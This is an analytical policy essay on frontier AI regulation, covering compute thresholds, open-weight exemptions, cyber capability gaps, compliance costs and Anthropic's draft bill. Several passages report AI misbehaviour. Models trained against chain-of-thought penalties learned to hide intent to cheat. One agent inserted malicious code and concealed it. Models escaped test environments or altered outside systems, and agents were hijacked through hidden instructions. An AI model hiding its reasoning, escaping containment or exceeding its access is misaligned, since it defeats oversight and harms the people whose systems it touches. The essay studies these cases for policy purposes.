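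In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued that reasoning in text has a safety benefit. On hard problems, they wrote, today's models need the written steps as working memory, so a model planning something harmful may have to put part of the plan into words. They warned that this benefit was fragile because heavier reinforcement learning could make the text less readable and new designs could remove the need for it. They recommended that developers test how easy their models are to monitor, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

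Evidence from 2026 supports the warning. According to 机器之心, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become somewhat less readable, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its reasoning on request. A model with that skill could leave incriminating steps out of the text. Both models still reason in words, so these changes happened without a switch to a design with hidden reasoning.

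A preference for text therefore burdens some models more than others, but it is justified on safety grounds as long as reading the text catches real misbehaviour that other methods would miss. The advantage that a compute threshold gives to sparse models has no such justification. The case for preferring text weakens if models keep getting better at working without text, or at writing text that does not reflect what they are doing.

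A badly written rule could speed up that decline. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model in training whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. A regulator that judged models by how innocent their reasoning looked would give developers a reason to use similar penalties. The regulator would do better to plant misbehaviour, measure how much of it the developer's monitors catch, and forbid training that rewards clean-looking reasoning.

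The regulator could also let developers choose the method. The developer of a hidden-state model would then pass too if it could catch 90 of the 100 cases by analysing the model's internal numbers. That would create demand for better tools to read hidden states, much as the sulphur standard's variable percentage created a market for dry scrubbers. If no such tool works yet, the rule still excludes hidden-state models, but developers can change that through research.

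Pachocki and Kaplan's disagreement also matters here. A limit on loss could preserve readable reasoning by slowing the growth of what models can do without it. But the limit could also make reasoning less readable if laboratories responded with the heavier reinforcement learning that Korbak and colleagues warned about. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### Changes already made and changes predicted

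Laboratories have already moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning on a large scale, as OpenAI's figures for 2023 to 2025 show. They did so when there was no limit on loss, so this is evidence that they can substitute one method for the other, but not that a rule made them do it. Three other changes are predictions: Kaplan's small base models with intensive later training, the use of text diffusion to escape a limit, and a retreat from hidden reasoning.

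Safety concerns have changed at least one training schedule. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on protecting its weights. The decision was voluntary, not a response to a legal threshold.

Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law. The company attributes this to better algorithms. Since June it has campaigned for a threshold ten times lower, which suggests that it did not design its models to avoid the law. Kaplan predicts that a developer could remain at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, even with no limits on its research.

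Avoidance is more likely at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which a small company can reach. A start-up planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could train on about a tenth less data, lose very little performance, and avoid the presumption that its model poses systemic risk. If many did so, training runs would cluster just below the threshold, with few just above it. Most developers keep their compute totals secret, so outsiders can't check for this pattern, but the AI Office can because it has the power to request those totals.

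## What happens when open-weight models are exempt?

A developer can also avoid some rules by changing how it distributes a model rather than how it trains one. The EU and the US federal government both treat open-weight models more leniently than models developers keep on their own servers. The EU drops some paperwork for freely licensed models but keeps its safety duties for the most capable ones. The US framework of August 2026 reportedly exempts open-weight models from government testing.

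| | EU exemption | US exclusion, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Free licence, no charge, public weights and basic information | Public weights |
| What the developer avoids | Technical documentation, documentation for business customers, an EU representative | Government testing before release |
| What still applies | Copyright policy, training-data summary | State laws such as SB 53 |
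| Most capable models | Not exempt | Exempt, at least in August 2026 |
| Text of the rule | Public | Unpublished |

### What the EU asks of a licence

In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) justifies the exemption on the grounds that freely licensed models help research and economic growth, and that a developer that publishes its weights has already made much of the model transparent. Published weights don't reveal the training data, however, so these developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of that data.

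To qualify, a licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. It can require users to credit the developer or to share their own versions on similar terms. It can also forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, if the ban is proportionate and doesn't single out particular groups. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires companies to get further permission once they have a certain number of users.

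The guidelines don't name any models, but some well-known ones clearly fail the licence test. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires a company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Cohere released the weights of its Command R model for non-commercial use only. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss pass because their standard software licences allow almost any use. It is unclear whether Kimi K2, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot released in 2025, passes. Its licence requires very large commercial users to display the model's name, and the Commission accepts terms about credit but rejects restrictions that depend on the number of users.

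The developer also can't charge for the model. The Commission counts it as charging if businesses have to pay while academics don't, if users must buy support, or if the model is available only on the developer's own website, where people pay or see advertisements. A developer can still give away the weights and sell optional extras, such as a premium version.

For Llama 3.1, the licence matters only for the smaller versions. By the 6ND formula, the 8-billion-parameter model took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train and the 70-billion one about 6 × 10^24. Both are below the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, so Meta could have claimed the exemption for them with a freer licence. The 405-billion-parameter model is above the threshold, and the European Commission confirms that developers of such models must meet every obligation whatever their licence. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about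 the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025) cites a count of 25 models above the threshold by February 2025, including Mistral Large 2, whose weights are public.

The EU exemption for open-weight models therefore reduces safety only a little. Sparse models such as R1 can avoid the systemic-risk duties, but only because of their low training compute, and a closed model could avoid them for the same reason.

### Claiming the exemption without earning it

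Developers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. Cerqueira Da Costa (2026), in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, argues that regulators lack the means to check these claims, so companies can call a restricted model open source, or "open-wash" it. He reports that 88 per cent of Chinese open models are accessible in the EU and 97 per cent have permissive licences, but only 12 per cent disclose basic information about their training data.

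He treats the missing data as a failure to meet the legal definition of open source. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, a model can qualify for the exemption without any information about its training data, as long as the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use. The developer would instead be breaking the duty to publish a data summary, which applies to closed models too. For models released before August 2025, that duty doesn't take effect until August 2027.

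His point about reach is stronger. A company that sells access in Europe can lose customers if it ignores EU law. A Chinese developer with no European office, staff or sales has little to lose, and once its weights are online it can't withdraw them. The US company Clearview AI, which collects photographs of faces, has refused to pay about €100 million in privacy fines from five European regulators.

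### Does the US exclusion cover only American models?

The US framework is unpublished, so everything known about its scope comes from unnamed people who described it to reporters. Ramkumar (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework exempts open models "made by U.S. companies". Hess (2026) gives the same limit in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*. Dahlkamp and colleagues describe an exemption for open models without mentioning nationality.

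The reports conflict less than they seem to, because Ramkumar also writes that only the makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability would submit them for testing. A Chinese open-weight model is neither closed nor American, so by this account it is outside the review too.

Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency, reports that other open-weight models may later face review if their abilities jump. PYMNTS relayed a similar plan the following week. Even under such a plan, US officials could not make a Chinese company hand over a model before publishing it. They could only test the weights afterwards, as they already do, or restrict the model's use in the United States.

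### The case for leaving open models out

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, says the exclusion seems to have resulted partly from a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. Nvidia publishes open-weight models and sells chips to anyone who runs AI models. By MacCarthy's account, the campaign began in response to officials who had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models as retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. MacCarthy teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, and his article is an opinion piece opposing the exclusion.

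MacCarthy agrees with the campaign that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but says this is no reason to exempt them from testing. He argues that publishing a model's weights is a business decision and has no bearing on whether the developer should first reduce the model's risks. In his example, version 1.1 of Meta's Muse Spark is closed, and Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. He sees no sense in exempting the newer version from tests that the older one would face.

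Supporters of the exclusion can reply that open models protect competition. Start-ups can adapt them cheaply. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns that without open models, everyone would have to rent AI from a few large companies. The article argues that licensing rules and uncertain liability favour closed developers, who control their models and can comply more easily. This is a good argument against a licensing system but a weaker one against a 30-day test, which delays a release without preventing it.

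Another reason for the exclusion is that, as Dahlkamp and colleagues note, open models did not yet offer the advanced abilities of the top American products. But the framework covers only models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, which already leaves out weaker open models. The exclusion therefore affects only open models strong enough to need testing.

The remaining reason is that controls on open models might be futile. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights "are shared globally in minutes" and that a ban would stop only law-abiding users. Users can also remove a model's safeguards, sometimes within minutes. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model whose safeguards had been removed how to make poliovirus. It answered, though the test did not show whether the answer would have worked.

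MacCarthy replies that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, through fine-tuning or distillation. This understates the difference between open and closed models, because an API provider can refuse to fine-tune a model on dangerous material and can close the accounts of people who try to copy it. A better reply is that testing a model before publication can still be useful because it doesn't have to rely on safeguards. Testers can measure what the model does without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

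### Are developers taking advantage?

If open-weight models were exempt, a developer might publish a model's weights just to avoid review. But a company that sells access would usually lose more money by publishing than by waiting for the review. Suppose a new model would earn $100 million a month for a year. A 30-day review would cost the developer about $100 million at most. If it published the weights instead, other companies could sell the same model, and losing half the sales would cost $600 million.

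There is no clear case yet of a company publishing weights to escape the review. Meta's plan for Muse Spark 1.2 comes closest, but Ramkumar's sources thought Meta might not have to submit its models in any case. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* observes that the leading American laboratories don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. The incentive to publish to avoid review is stronger for a developer that earns little from its API and had already considered publishing.

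There is better evidence that developers call restricted models "open". Cerqueira Da Costa cites Llama as the best-known case. But Meta was already calling Llama open source in 2023, before the AI Act became law, so the exemption can't have been its original reason. In the United States, outsiders don't know how the framework defines an open model, so they can't say whether a model whose weights are published under a research-only licence would count.

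Customers might also move to models that no government has reviewed. Many have moved to Chinese open models, which the Manhattan Institute calls the global default for developers who want to run and adapt a model themselves. The shift began well before the US framework. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen, compared with 140,000 of Llama, according to AI Frontiers.

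Price explains much of the move. In a simulated hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave to several models, a full run cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 (from the Chinese company Z.ai) and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The Manhattan Institute also blames the irregular timing of American open releases, which makes it hard for developers to plan around them. Anthropic's 19-day withdrawal of Fable 5 gave customers another reason to want a model that nobody can switch off, but no study has measured how many left because of it.

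### Marginal risk

Whether an exemption makes the world less safe depends on how much risk an open model adds to the risks that already exist. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this the marginal risk. It proposes that anyone who claims an open model is dangerous should first identify a specific threat, then assess how large it is without open models and how well existing defences cope. Only then should they estimate what the model adds and how easily society could defend itself against that addition, stating their assumptions. According to the paper, research at the time was not good enough to establish how large the marginal risk was.

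Suppose 2 out of 100 amateur hackers can break into a certain kind of network using textbooks and the web. With the best existing open model, 10 succeed, and with a new one, 12 do. The new model's marginal risk is 2 in 100 compared with the existing one and 10 in 100 compared with textbooks and the web. Both figures are correct, but people who want the model published will prefer the smaller one.

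Moonshot said in October 2026 that it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By that standard, an open model adds no risk if it is only as good at hacking as the best closed one. But a criminal who uses the closed model has to get past its filters and may lose the account. If those barriers stop nine attempts in ten, an open copy of the same model allows ten times as many attacks.

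The marginal risk of an open model also depends on how long after an equally capable closed model it appears, because defenders can use the closed model in the meantime. Imagine that a new closed model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and that defenders use it to repair 100 a month. If an equally capable open model appears after four months, 600 of those flaws are left for attackers to find. If it appears after ten months, none are left.

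### How far open models trail

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measured this gap for hacking. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that need more than ten years' experience. It also let them attack simulated company networks on their own. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI then looked for the closed model that each open model matched. AISI's later *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) used three new networks with stronger defences.

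| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Three newer networks | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 4 months |

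For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly in July, because it didn't try to get their best performance. But the simulated networks in that test had no staff defending them, so success there doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-defended company.

The gap looks longer on other measures. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The model looked competitive in DeepSeek's own report, but CAISI found it did worse on some tests DeepSeek had not reported. Developers publish the tests on which they do well, so outside results are a better guide.

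In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent in a joint AISI and CAISI test of cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2 per cent for top American models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Three months later, its successor, the 3-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a general index of ability, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). By December, AISI had found that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on the new networks, although neither model completed the hardest one.

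Since November, anyone has been able to download a model that matches Mythos 5 on these tests, although the US government restricted Mythos 5 in the summer. Anthropic now has stronger models, but the capability gap is a much weaker reason for an exemption than it was in August.

### Refusals and hijacking

Models differ in how readily they help with harmful requests as well as in capability, partly because of their training. In 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, using publicly available jailbreaks. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the DeepSeek models then gave detailed answers to requests about topics such as phishing and malware in 95 to 100 per cent of tests, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for the American models.

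The American group included gpt-oss, whose weights are also open, so the difference owes more to how the companies trained their models than to how they distributed them. This makes the figures weaker evidence against open weights than they are often taken to be. The figures also describe the models as their developers released them, and a determined attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss until it refused as rarely as DeepSeek's models do.

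CAISI also found DeepSeek's models far more vulnerable to agent hijacking. An attacker can hide instructions in a message that an AI agent reads while doing a task such as sorting a user's email, which puts even well-meaning users at risk. In a later assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI tried 31 published hijacking attacks, with instructions hidden in emails, calendar events and documents, and counted the most successful ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes GLM-5.2 as only a few months behind the frontier on ability but far behind on safety.

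CAISI is not neutral, because its mission includes advancing American leadership in AI. But AISI had a similar experience with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a task until the testers simply asked again. CAISI reports that in the joint test of Kimi K3, the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop working attacks.

### Incidents in 2026

The most serious known incidents of the year involved closed models. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. MacCarthy writes that an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and then hide what it had done. An outside testing company set up a security test wrongly, which allowed Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to reach the internet, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost four weeks after it started selling access to the model.

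According to security researchers MacCarthy cites, Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment, but it did not break into anyone else's systems. He reasonably takes this as evidence that open and closed models can misbehave in the same way. The count of incidents can't show that open models are safer, because the most capable models during the summer were closed, and their developers ran them in large numbers and kept records of their use. Developers who publish weights lack such records for downloaded copies.

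All of these incidents happened during tests or inside a developer's own systems, so they could have happened whether or not the developer later published the weights. Publication matters afterwards, if the developer wants to correct or withdraw the model.

### What defenders and researchers gain

Open weights also make some people safer. Users can keep their data private, and they get a model that its developer can't change or withdraw, which suits systems that have to keep working for years. AISI researchers rely on open weights for some of their safety work.

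A model that can find software flaws for an attacker can also find them for the software's owner. Aspen Digital cites evaluations by two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, in which GLM-5.2 did well against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities, at half the cost. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations check their own code, including old systems that get little attention. Small organisations gain most from a cheap model, but they are often the slowest to fix the flaws it finds, so attackers with the same model may exploit a flaw before it is fixed.

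### The cost of the US exclusion so far

The US exclusion has probably done little direct harm so far. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers would not have submitted them to the US government before release even if the framework had covered them. OpenAI tested gpt-oss thoroughly though it was not required to.

That could change if an American company released even one open model with the hacking ability of Mythos 5. Under the framework as reported, the company would not be asked to test it, while the release of a less capable closed model could be delayed by 30 days. MacCarthy thinks the United States also gave up diplomatic leverage by exempting all open models, because it could get China to cooperate on dangerous models by making access to the American market depend on safety tests.

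### Testing and staged release

Defenders and critics of open models agree on pre-release testing but disagree about what should follow an uncertain result. AI Frontiers, which argues that powerful open models should be permitted by default, accepts that developers may need to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with CAISI or AISI, and record why they decided to publish. MacCarthy wants the same test. Under the AI Frontiers approach, the government could restrict a model only with confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. MacCarthy would require the developer to bring the risk down before publishing. If a test found a one-in-five chance of serious danger, the developer could publish the model under the AI Frontiers approach but would have to delay under MacCarthy's.

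Releasing a model through an API before releasing its weights gives testers time to assess it. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, which it launched in mid-July 2026 with the weights due at the end of the month. The results of the joint British and American test came out in between, so outsiders learned roughly how dangerous the model was while Moonshot could still have withheld the weights.

Moonshot also tried to make K3.1 Pro safer before release. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed hacking-related material from the training data and reinforcement-learning tasks. The model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures. The measures doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the model still did better than Kimi K3. Moonshot kept the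 model's general coding skills, so the result fits the suspicion that filtering helps little against hacking.

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 24 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November, 11 days later. AISI published its comparison with Mythos 5 five weeks after that deadline. A staged release is useful only if the first stage is long enough for outside tests and the developer is willing to act on the results. Moonshot's schedule was voluntary, and the company had promised a release date before AISI's results were published.

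In October the Chinese government proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that help find vulnerabilities. If officials counted publishing weights as an export, Chinese developers might need approval before releasing a model like K3.1 Pro. The controls would then cover models that no American test can reach, but the proposal was still open for comment when Moonshot made its announcement.

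### Controls at hosting services

MacCarthy proposes that governments deal with dangerous open models through the companies that store and run them. Most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or use them on Amazon, Google or Microsoft servers, and all four companies are subject to US law. A ban would not remove every copy, but he expects that a dangerous model would then circulate underground and ordinary companies would avoid it. Khawam likewise argues that export controls can still work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

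Controls on hosting work better on large models than on small ones. If K3.1 Pro's 3 trillion parameters are compressed to half a byte each, as is common, the weights fill 1.5 terabytes, and a user would need at least 19 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold them. Few people own such equipment, but anyone could rent it for about $38 an hour at $2 per chip, so the rental company is a chokepoint. An 8-billion-parameter model compressed the same way takes up 4 gigabytes and runs on a laptop, so controls on hosting would do almost nothing to restrict a small model distilled from a large one.

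MacCarthy acknowledges that foreign hosts are the other gap and proposes cooperation with China to address it. A less drastic rule than a ban would require cloud companies that offer a powerful open model to filter requests and close abusers' accounts, much as API providers do. This would restore some of the protection lost when weights are open. Banks could still run the model on their own machines, but so could attackers, who would avoid these controls.

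### Antitrust protection in return for open releases

The leading American laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes that a laboratory claiming this protection should have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

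The main safety benefit would be that businesses could choose an American open model that resists jailbreaks and hijacking better than the Chinese ones many of them use now. They would benefit even though attackers could still remove the model's safeguards, because a bank that wants to protect its email agent has no reason to remove them. A fixed schedule would also give defenders a deadline for repairing the flaws that a model can find.

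The evaluation is the weak point of the trade. Laboratories are reluctant to publish their weights because they fear distillation, so a laboratory might be happy for its model to fail. It would then keep both its weights and its antitrust protection, unless the law required it to offer a safer version instead. Evaluators would also face pressure to pass models, because repeated delays would defeat the purpose of the trade. The evaluation would also share the main limitation of OpenAI's gpt-oss test, which is that attackers' methods improve after release.

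## Do safety standards protect the largest AI companies from competition?

An antitrust exemption is one way safety policy could help the companies already ahead, but critics of regulation more often point to compliance costs. These costs burden small companies most, so an incumbent may be better off with a rule than without it. The size of that advantage depends on how large compliance costs are relative to a rival's other costs of competing at the frontier.

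### The same cost at different sizes

Suppose a safety law costs every covered developer $5 million a year, an invented figure. A second version exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less, the threshold California uses.

| Yearly revenue | Cost without a cut-off | Cost with the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% of revenue | None |
| $500 million | 1% | None |
| $510 million | 1% | 1% |
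| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Without a cut-off, the smallest company's costs would be a thousand times the largest company's as a share of revenue. The cut-off exempts the smallest company completely. A company that has just passed $500 million in revenue still pays about a hundred times the share that the largest pays. Such a company competes more seriously with the incumbents than a start-up does, but a cost of 1 per cent of revenue would rarely stop it.

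The cut-off also penalises companies for growing just past $500 million in revenue. If a company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it needs $25 million in extra sales to earn back the $5 million. It would therefore make less profit with revenue of $510 million than with $500 million, and would make more only above $525 million. Such a company might postpone a contract until January to stay exempt for another year. Legislators could reduce the penalty by phasing in the duties between $500 million and $1 billion, but this would make the law more complicated. California also counts affiliates' revenue, so a start-up could lose its exemption when a large company buys it.

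### How a company can gain from a rule that costs it money

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out the theory in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company that sells below cost to drive out competitors must first lose money and hope to recover it later. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable from the start, even if the rivals stay in business, because they then charge more or sell less. In coal mining, for example, large mechanised producers could gain from an industry-wide wage rise because smaller mines used more labour per ton.

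In this model, the large company gains if the market price rises by more than its own average cost does. Suppose it sells 1 billion units a year, and a rule adds half a cent to its cost per unit and 10 cents to its rivals'. If the market price rises by 3 cents, the large company takes in $30 million more and pays $5 million more in costs.

Safety standards protect a large AI company from competition only if they cost its rivals more per unit than they cost the company, and customers have no cheaper supplier. The first condition holds in frontier AI for any smaller company that a law covers. The second is doubtful, because exempt start-ups and Chinese publishers of open weights can keep their prices low whatever American law requires of others, and the incumbents also undercut each other. According to EconoTimes, Sacks himself has argued that small specialised models put pressure on the closed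 providers with lower prices and faster responses.

The effect on competition also depends on the kind of cost. In the coal example, higher wages made every ton more expensive, but a yearly compliance bill does not change the cost of serving one more customer. A rival that has already paid the bill therefore has no reason to raise its prices. Such a bill protects incumbents only if it drives a rival out of the market or keeps one from entering.

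Entry is already very expensive. At the prices used earlier for training runs, $5 million is about 3 per cent of the cost of one run at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and few companies that could afford the run would be deterred by the cost of the paperwork. At the EU's threshold of 10^25, it is about 31 per cent of the cost of a run, which could change a start-up's plans. Standards are therefore most likely to keep competitors out when they combine a low threshold with no test of company size.

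A requirement that rivals can't meet at any price is a much stronger barrier than one that only raises their costs. The steel companies gained from the electrical code because it kept plastic tube out entirely. Similarly, a rule that in effect banned the release of capable open weights would remove some of the API providers' cheapest competitors, even if the paperwork cost nothing.

### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

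No frontier AI law has been in force long enough to show an effect on competition. The best evidence from another field concerns the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has restricted how organisations handle personal data since 25 May 2018.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation affected the vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. For *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), they repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 popular websites and recorded which vendors each one used. A week after the law took effect, websites were using 15 per cent fewer vendors for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and a standard index of market concentration rose by 17 per cent.

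That index is the sum of the squares of the vendors' market shares. A market with ten equal vendors would score 0.10, and a 17 per cent rise would take it to 0.117, about the score of a market with eight or nine equal vendors. Most of the actual increase came from vendors owned by Google and Facebook.

By the end of 2018 the overall effect had faded, though it lasted among advertising vendors, whom regulators watched most closely. The study also measured a vendor's share by how many websites used it, which is a weak indicator of revenue. Many websites changed their practices for all visitors, so American visitors were an imperfect comparison group.

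The study measured what the vendors' customers did. A website could face penalties for how its vendors handled data, so it had a reason to stay with well-known ones. The same could happen in AI even where a law exempts small developers. A bank might prefer a provider with a published safety framework and an outside audit, and an exempt start-up would have neither unless it chose to pay for them.

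Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel found larger effects in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Using a model of how developers decide to enter the market and how users choose apps, they estimated that the law would reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

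The study mainly compares the periods before and after the law, because there was no large group of similar apps that the law did not affect. Google was also removing low-quality apps from the store in those years. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, so the estimated loss depends heavily on the assumption that nobody can predict which new apps will succeed. The study also did not put a value on better privacy.

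Both studies concern the GDPR, which applied to organisations of nearly every size. A developer could register with the Play Store for $25, so even a modest legal bill was large compared with the cost of entry. California exempts developers of that size and covers companies that spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The EU's safety rules for frontier models resemble the GDPR more closely because they have no revenue exemption, but they apply only above a compute threshold that an ordinary app developer would never reach.

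### What compliance might cost

Few estimates of the cost of complying with frontier AI rules have been published. In 2025 Will Rinehart of AEI asked several language models to play compliance officers and estimate the work that an early version of New York's RAISE Act would require. Their guesses, which are not measurements of actual work, ranged from about 1,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year and from 300 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At an assumed $150 an hour, the first year would cost $165,000 to $420,000.

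The US Commerce Department made a lower estimate in 2024 for a rule it never completed. The rule would have required developers of the largest models to report regularly to the government on their training, security and tests. The department expected this to take about 5,000 hours a year in total, across no more than 15 companies. That is about 333 hours each, or $50,000 at the same rate.

Testing costs far more than reporting. A developer that employed six evaluators at $300,000 each and ran automated attacks on the scale of OpenAI's (about $1.4 million, as calculated earlier) would spend about $3.2 million. The hypothetical $5 million cost is therefore plausible for a demanding process rule like the EU's, but at least ten times too high for a rule that mostly requires disclosure.

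The sharpest public disagreement has been over a different part of the EU's AI Act, its rules for high-risk products such as recruitment software. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, calculated that a company with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 to bring one such product to market. The European Commission expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical product, plus a few thousand euros for checks.

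Most of the gap came from the cost of setting up a new quality management system, which a study for the Commission, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, had put at €193,000 to €330,000. The Center for Data Innovation included this cost in its total, but CEPS researchers replied that many companies already had such a system. Likewise, an estimate based on the extra costs of OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had safety frameworks, would be too low for a newcomer.

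### The bill that Anthropic drafted

These arguments all came up in a dispute over federal law in the autumn of 2026. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft treats models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

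Under the bill, outside evaluators would check the laboratories' models and tell the department about any imminent risk within 72 hours. The laboratories could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the evaluators could certify themselves, and the department would have no power to set standards for them later. The bill would also override state frontier laws such as SB 53.

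Hashim considers Anthropic's draft worse than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July that would license evaluators, though he credits the draft with good provisions on security and on AI that automates AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also thought the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but was not convinced that passing it would be better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would displace.

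Sacks objected from the other side. In October, 24/7 Wall St. reported, he conceded that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies". On 30 November he criticised a newer and more demanding plan from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, using the phrase "regulatory capture", which means that an industry has shaped regulation for its own benefit. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists the plan's main elements as compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the laboratories, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Under the plan, the government could also block training or releases. Sacks called these "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and said the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

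TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic defended the October draft, calling its contents "sensible policies". *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a fuller answer from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He promised to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish replied in December that a compute threshold of 10^25 would cover more of Anthropic's own models than of most rivals'.

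### What the draft would do to competitors

Anthropic's motives are weak evidence of the bill's effects. The steel companies sincerely believed that plastic tube was dangerous, but they still broke the law by excluding a competitor. A company can also write a good rule for selfish reasons.

McCandlish may be right about the number of models and still not have answered Sacks. Anthropic already has a safety framework, evaluators and compliance staff, so each additional covered model means another report and round of tests. A start-up that the law covers for the first time has to set all of this up from scratch. A size test like the one in Anthropic's June recommendation would be a better answer to Sacks.

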